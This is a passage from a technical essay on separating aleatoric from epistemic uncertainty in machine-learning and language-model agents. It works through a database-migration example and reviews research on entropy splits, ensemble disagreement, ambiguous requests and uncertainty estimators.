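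These results don't depend on telling ignorance from randomness, because the tasks contain little randomness that could wrongly raise the bonus. A harder test would put a television showing random pictures in the kitchen. A model that had learned that the pictures are random would keep generating different ones, so $U$ would stay high in front of the screen, and a large enough $\beta$ would keep the robot there.

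## Is ignorance always reducible, and randomness never?

In Case A, nothing the agent could look up would predict the next timeout. Suppose an engineer starts logging network load and finds after a few months that the network is busy a quarter of the time. When it is busy, 65% of runs time out, and when it is quiet, 5% do, so the overall rate is still 20%. An agent that checks the load before running the script has an average of 0.448 bits of entropy left, instead of 0.722. The network behaves as before, but the agent can now find out something it previously had to treat as chance.

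Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen would relabel that part of the uncertainty as epistemic, because the modeller now sees a way to reduce it. According to *Position*, they conclude that there is no true division between the two kinds of uncertainty, and that modellers use the labels only to show other people which uncertainties they intend to reduce. The labels can still help an engineering team decide what to measure.

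The choice of label also has consequences, whatever anyone intends. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warn that epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another, which a modeller who misclassifies the uncertainty may overlook. If the agent runs ten migrations in the same hour, under the same load, the chance that all ten time out is about $0.25 \times 0.65^{10}$, or 1 in 300, compared with 1 in 10 million if the timeouts were independent. An agent may reasonably decide not to measure the load, but it should still treat it as an unknown that all ten runs share.

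Logging the load adds a new kind of information about each run, while logging more runs adds more of the same kind. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with two groups of data points that overlap when described by one feature but separate cleanly when described by two. Heiss and colleagues give the rule that, in a table of past runs, adding rows reduces epistemic uncertainty and adding columns reduces aleatoric uncertainty.

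New columns usually increase epistemic uncertainty, because the agent must make more detailed estimates from the same data. With 200 past runs, it can estimate a single timeout rate of 20% with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Only about 50 of those runs were on a busy network, so its estimate of the 65% timeout rate on a busy network has a standard error of nearly 7 points. A new column can also make a particular forecast less certain. If the agent learns that the network is busy, the entropy of its forecast rises from 0.722 to 0.934 bits, although checking the load lowers the entropy on average.

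Under this rule, the uncertainty in Case B is aleatoric if the database setting isn't yet a column in the agent's data. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen would call it epistemic, since the agent can see how to reduce it. All of these researchers would agree that reading the setting helps. Heiss and colleagues acknowledge that others use the words differently, and that their own rule depends on what counts as a row. For example, measuring hospital patients' condition more often adds columns if each row is a patient, but adds rows if each row is a measurement.

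### When the model is too simple

A model that can't represent the true pattern makes errors that no amount of data will remove, and researchers disagree about what to call the resulting uncertainty. Suppose a migration script fails when a database has exactly one of two extensions, and works when it has both or neither. All four combinations are equally common. A logistic regression that adds up a separate contribution from each extension can't represent this rule. However many migrations it learns from, its best forecast is a 50% chance of failure for every database. Every regression in an ensemble would give that same forecast, so the entropy split would count the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. Yet an engineer could remove that uncertainty by adding one term to the model for databases that have both extensions.

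*Position* describes the two sides of the dispute. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever remains after the best model of the chosen type is fitted to unlimited data. They would call this bit aleatoric, which preserves the principle that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate. Others call variation aleatoric only if no model could predict it from the given inputs. They consider the bit epistemic because a better model would remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman take this second position. Their epistemic uncertainty includes doubt about whether the learner has found the best model of its type and about whether that type is good enough.

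Heiss and colleagues think *Position* overstates the conflict. They point out that the conflict disappears when the models are expressive enough, and that a sufficiently large neural network can approximate practically any function over a bounded range of inputs. This answers the example of the two extensions, which even a tiny network could handle. But this result guarantees only that a suitable network exists, and training on the available data may not find it. A more expressive model also can't make up for a missing input, such as the database setting in Case B.

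Either label can mislead a team. *Position* notes that a practitioner who calls the remaining error aleatoric may never try a richer model or another source of data. But one who calls it epistemic, and assumes more examples will reduce it, could log another million migrations and still forecast 50%.

### Uncertainty in the middle of a conversation

An agent that can ask questions complicates the labels further. Suppose a user asks an agent to migrate "the customer database", and the company has two databases that fit the description. *Position* represents everything said up to time $t$ as a string $x_t$. Given only that string, a predictor can only guess which database the user means, so the uncertainty seems aleatoric. If the agent asks and gets an answer, the conversation becomes a new string, $x_{t+1}$, with lower uncertainty. On this view, the question didn't reduce the uncertainty at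 $x_t$. But one could equally call the uncertainty at $x_t$ epistemic, because the agent could ask.

*Position* uses a conversation as its example because the input is text both before and after the question. With a table of data, one could reply that a new column changes the kind of input, so it is no surprise if the label changes too.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had considered a similar puzzle in engineering. *Position* applies their answer to agents, treating uncertainty as epistemic until the agent decides to stop asking questions, and as aleatoric after that. If the agent later thinks of another question, the uncertainty becomes epistemic again. *Position* concludes that the two labels don't suit agents that interact with people.

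The argument works against any label that depends only on the conversation so far, $x_t$. It is weaker once someone also specifies what the agent may do next. If the agent may ask one question after $x_t$, it can work out from its beliefs how much it expects to learn, whereas without that permission it can expect to learn nothing. These results don't contradict each other because they answer different questions about the same string.

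*Position* makes three research proposals, one of which is to study the uncertainty that arises when users leave out the details of a task or the facts needed to do it. A question about when the first Harry Potter film was released, for example, has different answers for different countries. Min and colleagues (2020) found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries. More training can't supply the missing detail, because only the user knows which country they had in mind.

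Another proposal is for agents to learn interactively, by choosing questions that help with the current request. The agent would have to consider whether the user is likely to know the answer and how many questions they will put up with. *Position* also proposes that agents express their remaining uncertainty in words, by telling the user which possibilities are left, why the agent can't decide between them and what would settle the matter. The earlier version in ICLR Blogposts suggests sorting uncertainties by their source or by the task, and cites a list of eleven sources in language processing that don't fit the two categories.

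*Position* also accepts that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" still convey a rough idea and are useful during training, especially for choosing which examples to learn from, provided researchers define the terms. It considers the objection that agents could learn when to ask questions from records of past conversations. That might be enough for standardised exchanges such as customer service, but an agent that copied the usual pattern could ask for something the user had already told it. Finally, it concedes that numbers are better than explanations when the recipient is another program, such as one that abstains above a threshold. This is a large concession for agents, because a forecast about a migration often goes straight to the program that decides whether to run it.

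### Ignorance that more training data cannot reduce

*Position* relies on examples and on conflicts between published definitions. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that measuring epistemic uncertainty by mutual information is inconsistent with defining it as the part of uncertainty that more training data would remove, or in Kendall and Gal's words, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Both are among the field's most common commitments.

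The proof uses an example with a hidden bit $J$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observations come from two regions. In region 0, every outcome is a fair coin flip independent of $J$. In region 1, the outcome always equals $J$. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict an outcome $Y_\star$ in region 1.

Any set of training data is equally likely whether $J = 0$ or $J = 1$, so by Bayes' rule the predictor still gives each value a probability of 50% after a million examples. Its forecast for region 1 therefore has an entropy of one bit. Someone who knew $J$ would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information between $J$ and the outcome is the full bit. Measured by mutual information, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. But training data never remove any of it, so by the definition none of it is epistemic, and with only two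 categories it would have to be aleatoric. The measure and the definition therefore can't both be right. A single observation in region 1, however, would reveal $J$ and remove the whole bit.

Case B has the same structure. The other databases are region 0, and the one the agent has to migrate is region 1. The agent can learn from the logs of a thousand healthy databases that the script works when the setting is right, but not how someone configured this one. The 0.722 bits remain until the agent reads the setting. The example also fits an agent that has read an unusual setting but doesn't know what the script does under it because all the logs come from databases with the usual setting. In that case, the informative observation would be one trial run on a copy with the unusual setting.

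To state the result generally, Young defines an acquisition class $\mathcal{A}$ as a set of plans for collecting data, one of which is to collect nothing. The epistemic uncertainty that the class can't remove is

$$\text{EU}^{\mathcal{A}}_\infty = \inf_{a \in \mathcal{A},\, k} \ \mathbb{E}\big[ I(J; Y_\star \mid D_n, Z^a_{1:k}) \big] ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $D_n$ is the existing data and $Z^a_{1:k}$ stands for $k$ further observations collected under plan $a$. The infimum is the lowest value that any plan can reach or approach. Adding plans to the class can lower this floor but never raise it.

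Uncertainty then has three parts. The aleatoric part would remain even if the agent knew $J$. More data from the usual source would remove the *sample-reducible* part. The *mechanism-reducible* part disappears only if the agent gets data in some other way.

All three parts can occur in one migration. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the setting is wrong, which would always make the script fail. If the setting is right, the script depends on a network that the agent considers equally likely to be sound or to drop half of all runs. The forecast is then a 40% chance of failure, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. Even if the agent knew the setting and the state of the network, 0.40 bits would remain on average. The agent could use logs of other migrations over the same network to learn whether it drops runs, which would remove 0.12 bits. The remaining 0.45 bits concern the setting on this database,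 so only a different kind of check can remove them. An ordinary entropy split would combine the last two parts into a single epistemic figure of 0.57 bits, without separating the 0.12 bits that the logs could remove from the 0.45 bits that they couldn't.

Young also calculates how quickly each source of data helps when observations are noisy. Suppose outcomes in region 1 match $J$ only 90% of the time. The epistemic part is then 0.53 bits, and data from region 0 still remove none of it. Each observation in region 1 multiplies an upper bound on the remainder by 0.6, so less than 0.01 bits remain after ten observations.

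Real training data may well include a few relevant examples. Young shows that the textbook definition is then literally true but may be of no practical use. If one training example in 10,000 comes from region 1, unlimited data will eventually reveal $J$, but after 7,800 examples, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains on average.

### What one more observation is worth

Young derives an exact formula for how much an observation $Z$ is expected to reduce the epistemic part. The information that $Z$ and the outcome $Y_\star$ together provide about $J$ is the same whichever of them the agent learns first:

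$$I(J; Z) + I(J; Y_\star \mid Z) = I(J; Y_\star) + I(J; Z \mid Y_\star) .$$

Moving two terms across gives the reduction:

$$I(J; Y_\star) - I(J; Y_\star \mid Z) = I(J; Z) - I(J; Z \mid Y_\star) .$$

The observation's value for the forecast is the information it gives about $J$, minus the information about $J$ it would still give someone who already knew the outcome. In Case B, the setting gives 0.722 bits about $J$. Someone who had seen the script fail or succeed would already know the setting, so nothing is subtracted. But suppose $J$ also includes which of two equally likely people owns the database, which has no effect on the script. Looking up the owner gives one bit about $J$, but it would give the same bit to someone who knew the outcome, so its value for the forecast is zero. An agent that checked whatever was most informative about $J$ would look up the owner before the setting.

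The formula can also give a negative result. Suppose two fair coins have landed independently and an agent has to predict the second. Knowing the first would not help, so the agent's one bit of uncertainty is all aleatoric. Now the agent learns only that the two coins match. It still gives the second coin a 50% chance of heads, but looking at the first coin would now reveal the second, so the whole bit has become epistemic.

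Young finds a milder version of this effect with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. Two candidate models agree exactly from −3 to 3, the range the training data cover, but one allows the curve to swing more widely outside it. Nothing observed inside the range can show which model is right. In simulations, the epistemic part of a prediction at 4 rose with every increase in training data, growing by about a quarter overall, from 0.0166 bits with 2 points to 0.0209 bits with 32. For a prediction at 8, much further from the data, the rise was too small to measure.

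Young concludes that collecting more of the same data in such cases is worth at most zero, which is true of the epistemic part but not of the forecast as a whole. On average, more data never increase the total entropy of a forecast, so when the epistemic part grows, the aleatoric part must shrink by at least as much. In the Gaussian-process example, nearby observations help locate the curve under either model, which makes the prediction more precise overall. An agent shouldn't treat a rise in the epistemic part as a sign that more data are making its forecast worse. In the two-coin example, the rise is even useful, because the agent now has something worth checking.

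The epistemic part can't fall when the training data carry no information about $J$, so a clear fall would prove that they carry some. Young turns this into a statistical test that compares estimates from small and large datasets. The test gave no false positives in ten runs on a pair of models that the data couldn't distinguish, and it detected the difference in all ten runs on a pair that the data could distinguish. Failing to detect a fall doesn't prove that the data carry no information, because the epistemic part may be falling slowly. The test also requires an accurate measure of the epistemic part, which Young could calculate because the candidate models were known.

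### Why networks can agree about something they don't know

For most real systems, engineers would have to estimate the epistemic part from how much the models in an ensemble disagree. Young proves that this estimate can fail in two opposite ways.

Networks can agree with each other even when ignorance remains. If training has a single best solution and every network gets close to it, the networks must end up agreeing. When the data carry no information about $J$, the best solution is to hedge, so every network forecasts 50% for region 1. Similarly, every network trained without the database setting would forecast 20% in Case B. To represent the ignorance correctly, some networks would have to predict as if $J = 0$ and others as if $J = 1$. Ordinary training penalises this because such a network predicts worse on average than one that hedges.

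Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the version of the problem with 10% noise, in which the true epistemic part is 0.53 bits. The ensembles' estimate was 0.33 bits after ten training steps and 0.0005 bits after 30,000. The early figure was no more meaningful than the late one, because it reflected the networks' random starting values.

Starting values can also produce disagreement that never goes away. Young analyses linear models with more adjustable weights than training examples. Training changes the weights only in directions that the examples cover, so in every other direction each model keeps its random starting values. If the starting values have standard deviation $\alpha$, and the true weights come from a distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the ensemble's variance for a new input is $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ times the correct epistemic variance. The estimate is therefore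 right only when $\alpha$ equals $\tau$, and doubling $\alpha$ quadruples the apparent ignorance without changing what the models have learned. Simulations with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 models matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

Both proofs describe idealised training, and Young places practical ensembles somewhere between the two. The proofs give a reason to doubt that low disagreement in a well-trained ensemble means low ignorance, especially in situations its training data never covered, though they don't imply that disagreement is always useless.

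### Is everything epistemic reducible by some data?

Young expects most practitioners to reply that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data or other, and not only by more of the same training data. An observation in region 1 would then qualify. Young agrees that this reply removes the contradiction. If every way of collecting data is allowed, the definition gives the same answer as mutual information.

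If we accept this reply, we can no longer call an uncertainty reducible without saying who could collect what information. The reply also doesn't match how researchers use the word "reducible" in practice. Many systems respond to a high epistemic estimate by gathering more examples from the usual source, and researchers often check a new estimator by showing that its epistemic estimate falls as the training set grows. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) does this for a method called MoDEX, training it on increasingly large parts of CIFAR-10 and testing it on a fixed set of images.

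That check is reasonable for CIFAR-10, because the test images come from the same source as the training images, so more examples should reduce ignorance about them. But an estimator could pass the check and still fail to account for an unread database setting. Worse, a perfect estimator would fail the check in Case B, because its epistemic figure would correctly stay at 0.722 bits however many logs it received.

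The "some data or other" reply also makes more uncertainty reducible than its defenders want. If any conceivable measurement counts, the network load in Case A counts too, and even uncertainty about the roll of a die becomes reducible. Young's proof avoids this by fixing in advance which facts $J$ contains. If $J$ contains only the average timeout rate, the agent in Case A has no epistemic uncertainty. If it also contains the load at the moment of the run, 0.274 of the 0.722 bits become epistemic. So mutual information also depends on a choice about which facts count as knowable.

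Young credits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, among others, with related points, and doesn't claim to be the first to notice that the source of an uncertainty is separate from its reducibility. The contradiction takes only a few lines to prove. The formula for the value of an observation and the distinction between collecting more data and collecting different data are more useful to someone building an agent.

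### Ignorance that makes no difference

Some ignorance remains even with unlimited data but doesn't affect any prediction. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) studies networks with a single layer of hidden neurons. If two neurons swap places along with their connections, the weights change but the output doesn't. A network with five different hidden neurons can compute the same function in 120 arrangements, and no dataset can distinguish between them. If the network has more neurons than it needs, two of them can also split one neuron's contribution to the output in any proportion.

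Rügamer generated data from a network with five hidden neurons and used training sets of 64 to 16,384 examples. As the data grew, predictions converged on the true function, but the variance of the weights stayed constant. When Rügamer looked at only one ordering of the neurons, that variance disappeared, so it had come entirely from the different possible orderings.

More training data also don't reduce the ignorance in Young's example, but there the prediction depends on the unknown fact. By Young's formula, learning which arrangement a network uses has no value, like learning who owns the database. Mutual information between the weights and the outcome correctly excludes this kind of ignorance, whereas a measure of how widely the weights vary would include it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* similarly warns against treating uncertainty about parameters as uncertainty about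 predictions.

The arrangement can matter to engineers who work with the weights directly. Rügamer found that when a network learns one task after another, the arrangement distorts estimates of which weights are important and makes the network too resistant to change. An agent that only needs to know whether a script will fail can ignore the arrangement.

### Specifying what an agent can find out

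An agent's designer should therefore list the checks the agent can make before each decision, what each can reveal and what resources each requires. The table shows how many points three sources of information would be worth to the migration agent if a failed run loses 20 points, before any deduction for the resources they require. The values are for an agent that already knows the general failure rates and how they depend on the load.

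| Source of information | Case A, where load predicts timeouts | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| More logs from other databases | 0 | 0 |
| Current network load | 2.4 | 0 |
| This database's setting | 0 | 4 |

If checking the load deducts 3 points, the agent in Case A should treat the timeouts as chance, even though it knows how to predict some of them. If a better monitoring tool lowers the deduction to 1 point, the agent should check. An agent that can also wait for a quiet network has more to gain, since a run then has an expected value of 8.5 points instead of 4, before subtracting points for the delay.

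The list also has to reflect permissions and deadlines. If the agent in Case B isn't allowed to read the settings, the list should include asking a database administrator to read them. But asking doesn't belong on the list if the maintenance window closes in ten minutes and the administrator would take an hour to reply.

An agent may be right to accept an uncertainty as chance today even if its maintainers should spend the next few months reducing it, because some checks are available only to them. When the engineer first thought of recording the network load, it was too late to help with that day's migration, and it took months of logs to establish that load predicted timeouts. The maintainers need a separate, longer-term list of checks, which can include adding columns to the logs, running trials under rare settings and using a more flexible model.

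## Why is the entropy split ill-posed for a language model?

Many agents forecast by asking a language model what will happen. Suppose the migration agent asks a model a thousand times whether the script will fail, and 20% of the answers are "yes". In Case A, a model could answer this way because it had learned from logs that timeouts make one run in five fail. In Case B, a model could give the same answers because it had learned that one database in five has the bad setting. A model that had learned almost nothing about migrations might also answer "yes" 20% of the time. A million more samples would make the percentage more precise, but wouldn't help the agent decide whether to read the setting.

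A problem is ill-posed when the available information doesn't determine a single answer. The entropy split compares the forecasts of several candidate models, but a deployed language model is one fixed set of weights. With one candidate, the overall forecast $\bar p$ is simply that candidate's forecast $p_1$, so the mutual information is

$$H(\bar p) - H(p_1) = 0 .$$

All 0.722 bits then count as aleatoric in both Case A and Case B. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that this happens even when the uncertainty reflects missing knowledge. The formula gives zero epistemic uncertainty for any single candidate, so the zero here is not a measurement.

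Many language models write out reasoning before they answer, and treating each sampled piece of reasoning as a candidate model leads to the opposite error. If each sample ends in a definite "yes" or "no", the candidates' average entropy is zero, so all 0.722 bits count as epistemic, again in both cases. EpicWorldModel's random seeds had the same effect.

### What else changes the entropy

Even the total entropy is hard to define, because many texts can describe the same outcome. Suppose the model has five equally likely answers, four saying that the script will work and one saying that it will fail. The entropy over texts is then $0.722 + 0.8 \times 2 \approx 2.32$ bits, of which 1.6 bits come from the choice of words. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy to remove this part by grouping answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy.

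Grouping actions by meaning may not be enough for an agent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that whether two actions are equivalent also depends on their consequences for the task. For example, a script that fails halfway leaves tables partly rewritten, unlike one that fails before changing anything.

Sampling settings also change the entropy, even though the weights and whatever the model has learned about migrations stay the same. Users can often set a model's temperature $T$, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results. Suppose "yes" and "no" are single tokens with probabilities of 20% and 80% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, "yes" falls to 6% and the entropy is 0.32 bits, while at 2, "yes" rises to 33% and the entropy is 0.92 bits. At a temperature of zero, the model always answers "no" and the entropy is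 zero.

Training a raw text predictor to act as an assistant also changes its probabilities. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compared raw and assistant versions of several models on questions with more than one correct answer. For most questions, the assistant versions gave the same answer every time, so their entropy fell to zero.

### When the forecast alone is enough

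Tomov and colleagues define the two kinds of uncertainty by comparing the model's forecast $p$ with the true distribution of answers $p^*$:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y) \log_2 p(y) = H(p^*) + \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) .$$

The left side is the average logarithmic loss, which they call total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution, and the epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from that distribution.

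In Case A the forecast matches the truth, so the epistemic part is zero. In Case B the script is certain either to work or to fail. The epistemic part is $-\log_2 0.8 \approx 0.32$ bits if it works and $-\log_2 0.2 \approx 2.32$ bits if it fails. Weighted by their 80% and 20% chances, these average 0.722 bits, the same as the mutual information. The mutual information is therefore the epistemic part that an agent with well-founded beliefs should expect. Tomov and colleagues measure the actual epistemic part, which an agent can't calculate without knowing the truth. It can also be zero by luck, since an agent that guessed 20% with no evidence might happen to be right.

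If every question has exactly one correct answer, the entropy of the forecast is a good guide to the epistemic part. With two possible outcomes, an entropy of 0.722 bits means that the correct one has a probability of at most 80%, so the epistemic part is at least 0.32 bits. Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small epistemic part, because the model may be confidently wrong. But Tomov and colleagues prove that confident mistakes must be rare if the model often makes confident forecasts and its average loss is low. An agent that knows its network is reliable, as in Case B, can therefore treat the entropy as a measure of ignorance.

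The guarantee disappears when the true distribution could be anything. Tomov and colleagues show that, for any forecast over $K$ possible answers, the epistemic part is zero if the true distribution equals the forecast. It is at least $\log_2 K$ bits if the answer with the lowest forecast probability is certain to be correct, because that probability is at most $1/K$. With the 20% forecast, the epistemic part is zero in Case A and 2.32 bits for a script that is certain to fail. Any formula that receives only the forecast must return the same number for both.

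The result assumes that forecasting is a choice among a fixed list of distinct answers, and that a better model of the same type could match the truth, so any mismatch counts as epistemic. More importantly, it assumes that the formula uses only the forecast and that the truth could be anything. Tomov and colleagues point out that randomness is not a problem if its amount is known. If the truth were known to be a fair coin, the gap between forecast and truth could be computed exactly from the forecast, and a confident forecast would be a sign of ignorance.

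The result also doesn't cover ensembles, since two ensembles with the same average forecast can have very different members. For ensembles, Tomov and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the average can be exactly right however much the members disagree. In their example, each member is certain of a different answer, and all the answers are in fact equally likely. But an agent that held those beliefs would have ruled out the truth, and its average would be right only by accident. The example shows only that disagreement doesn't guarantee a large error, so disagreement may still indicate ignorance.

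### Questions with several correct answers

To test estimators under ambiguity, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known answer distributions. They took two existing question sets and estimated each answer's probability by counting how often English Wikipedia states the corresponding fact. For a question asking for one component of the fire triangle (the three things a fire needs), they found 31 passages about heat, 32 about fuel and 25 about oxygen, so the three answers are about equally likely. The resulting datasets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar probabilities.

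They then tried seven estimators on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, each in a raw and an assistant version. The table covers three of the estimators. Each score is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the larger epistemic part, so 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA is a standard set of questions with one correct answer each. The linear probe is a simple predictor trained on the model's internal activations, and the ensemble consists of the three models.

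| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Both the paper and its workshop version, *Entropy Is Not Enough*, describe performance under ambiguity as close to random. That is true of the ensemble on MAQA\*, but a score of 0.67 on AmbigQA\* is clearly better than chance. AmbigQA\* also contains many questions with almost no ambiguity, and entropy should still work on those.

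The problem may get worse as models improve. From the smallest to the largest of four Gemma 3 models, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues explain that a small model often doesn't know any of the correct answers and guesses widely, so its high entropy indicates ignorance. Larger models have lower entropy on average and match the true distributions more closely, so more of their remaining entropy may come from questions with several correct answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many estimators did worse than chance because a confident forecast there matches the truth poorly.

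Tomov and colleagues conclude that the internal activations contain no information beyond the forecast. Their results leave some doubt, because the linear probe had the best or joint best score on MAQA\* for all six models, although it had the advantage of training on questions from the same dataset. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* cites work by Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) in which small probes separated questions that nobody can answer from questions that a larger model can answer. Activations may therefore help somewhat, and the impossibility result doesn't rule this out.

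A more serious reservation is that the "true" distribution, how often Wikipedia mentions heat, fuel or oxygen, isn't a fact about chance in the world. A model that always answered "oxygen" would never be wrong, but by this measure its epistemic part would be about 3 bits. Assistant versions tend to repeat one answer, so the measure may overstate their ignorance. A timeout rate is different because a good forecast should match it. The impossibility result applies directly to the migration agent, but the size of the drop in the experiments may not carry over.

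### Can separate training escape the result?

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) cites the impossibility result and claims to get around it. The paper correctly attributes the result to Tomov and colleagues, and credits Osband and colleagues (2022) with a related argument that a forecast for a single input isn't enough to separate ignorance from randomness. However, it also applies the result to ensembles, even though an ensemble provides its members' individual forecasts.

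Their system resembles the one Mukherjee and other colleagues built for restaurant reviews the same year. One module produces the aleatoric number and learns from how much people disagreed about a text. Another produces the epistemic number and, in the February version of the paper, learns from the size of the system's mistakes. The researchers freeze the network that processes the text so that training one module can't change the other.

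The impossibility result doesn't apply to this system, because both modules receive a representation of the text and not just a forecast. It also wouldn't apply to a single module trained to produce both numbers, because the text and the labels provide the extra information needed to avoid it. Training the modules separately is a design choice, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't by itself make the two numbers uncorrelated.

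On five datasets, the correlation between the two numbers was between 0.05 and 0.08, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 for standard methods. Part of the difference came from a training penalty on correlation. Without it, the correlation on restaurant reviews was between 0.12 and 0.23, still much lower than for standard methods but above the 0.1 claimed in the February version for separation alone. Low correlation is weak evidence in any case, because two random numbers would also be uncorrelated.

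A better test compares the aleatoric number with the true entropy on MAQA\*. The correlation was 0.45, against 0.31 for the best competing method. However, the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the module was also trained on the Wikipedia-based entropies. If it was, the result shows only that a module can learn to predict its training target.

The epistemic number detected mistakes better than standard methods did, especially when questions were ambiguous. From the least to the most ambiguous questions on MAQA\*, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65, while standard methods fell from between 0.71 and 0.74 to about 0.52. But a mistake doesn't always indicate ignorance. In Case A, an agent that forecasts an 80% chance of success is as well informed as it can be, yet one run in five still fails.

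This matters because the February version trains the epistemic module on the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For the migration forecast, the difference is 0.2 when the script works and 0.8 when it fails, so the average is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$. This average is the same in Case A and over many databases that look like the one in Case B, so a module that learned the target perfectly would give the same epistemic number in both cases.

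### The same arithmetic with the labels swapped

Training a large language model many times to get an ensemble is usually too expensive, and many companies don't release their models' weights. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) therefore vary the question instead of the model. They first tried approximating an ensemble by giving ChatGPT different worked examples in the prompt, but the resulting estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were barely higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones.

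Their own method, input clarification ensembling, has two steps. A language model first writes several clarifications of the request, each of which settles what an ambiguous part means. For a question about the president of "this country", one clarification might specify the United States. The model then answers the question under each clarification, and the researchers split the entropy of the combined answers:

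$$H(Y) = I(Y; C) + \mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y \mid C)\big] ,$$

where $C$ is the clarification. This is the usual entropy split with clarifications in place of candidate models. But Hou and colleagues call the mutual information *aleatoric*, because it comes from ambiguity in the request, and call the average entropy *epistemic*.

The same numbers can get opposite labels under the two readings. In an earlier example, an unread setting decided whether the script failed 5% or 80% of the time. Suppose instead that the user asks about "the customer database" and the company has two. The calculation is the same if the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the user means the first, where the script fails 5% of the time, and a 20% chance that the user means the second, where it fails 80% of the time.

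| What varies | Mutual information, 0.348 bits | Average entropy, 0.374 bits | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate model | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Depeweg and colleagues |
| The interpretation of the request | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Hou and colleagues; Walha and colleagues |

Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, use the second reading with a different measure of spread. Their measure allows degrees of similarity between answers, whereas ordinary entropy treats two answers as either the same or different. They put the similarities in a matrix and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues. Two equally common answers with no similarity give 1 bit. If their similarity is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the eigenvalues are 0.8 and 0.2 and the result is 0.722 bits.

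Walha and colleagues also prove that any concave measure of uncertainty can be split in this way using any variable. The variable need not be a model or an interpretation, because the one-line proof only adds and subtracts the same average. The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" come entirely from what a researcher believes about the variable.

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the average entropy estimates epistemic uncertainty only if ambiguous input is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty, and that their usage departs from the traditional definition. They rely mainly on the other part of the split, the mutual information. The condition fails in Case A, where the request is clear and the timeouts are random. Every clarification would be empty, so the mutual information would be zero and all 0.722 bits would count as epistemic. Case B would give the same result. Input clarification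 therefore classifies the uncertainty in both cases as epistemic, whereas using a single set of weights classifies it as aleatoric.

### Is an unclear request a kind of randomness?

Hou and colleagues classify ambiguity as aleatoric because it would remain however well the model learned. But by that test, the unread setting in Case B is aleatoric too. What the user means is usually also a fact the agent can find out, in this case by asking. The agent has to treat the ambiguity like chance only when it can't ask, either because the user is unavailable or because the question is an old one in a dataset.

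Some requests are unclear because the user hasn't decided what they want. The agent then has no hidden fact to find, but asking a question may still help by making the user choose.

Researchers don't all mean the same thing by ambiguity. Tomov and colleagues study only questions that have several correct answers however carefully someone words them. Hou and colleagues study questions that a clarification would settle, which Tomov and colleagues exclude. Both groups call what they study aleatoric. Hou and colleagues recommend making the request more specific when their aleatoric estimate is high. An engineer who combined that estimate with the common rule that aleatoric uncertainty isn't worth investigating would build an agent that fails to ask for clarification exactly when it should.

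An agent doesn't have to choose between the two readings, because the entropy can be split twice. Let $\theta$ stand for unknown facts about the databases. Then

$$H(Y) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; \theta \mid C) + \mathbb{E}\big[H(Y \mid C, \theta)\big] .$$

Suppose the 5% failure rate on the first database comes from random timeouts, while the 80% on the second comes entirely from a setting the agent hasn't read. The 0.722 bits then consist of 0.348 bits about what the user means, 0.144 bits about the setting and 0.229 bits of chance. How much each check removes depends on the order. If the agent reads the second database's setting before asking the user, it can expect to remove only 0.037 bits, because the user probably means the first database anyway. Asking first shows the agent whether the setting is worth reading.

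### Attempts to estimate the parts anyway

Some researchers keep the usual reading and try to restore the missing candidates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* lists several ways to do this, including ensembles of adapters and probability distributions over an adapter's weights. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained on top of a frozen model, so training ten adapters takes far less compute than training ten language models. These methods assume that the relevant ignorance shows up as differences between adapters, but the adapters all share one frozen model and may all inherit the same gaps in what it learned.

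Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, don't need a second model at all. They use the variance split, whose epistemic part is the variance of the predicted probability across different plausible weights. To estimate it from one set of weights, they calculate how much the probability would change if each weight changed slightly. The estimate is the sum of the squares of these sensitivities:

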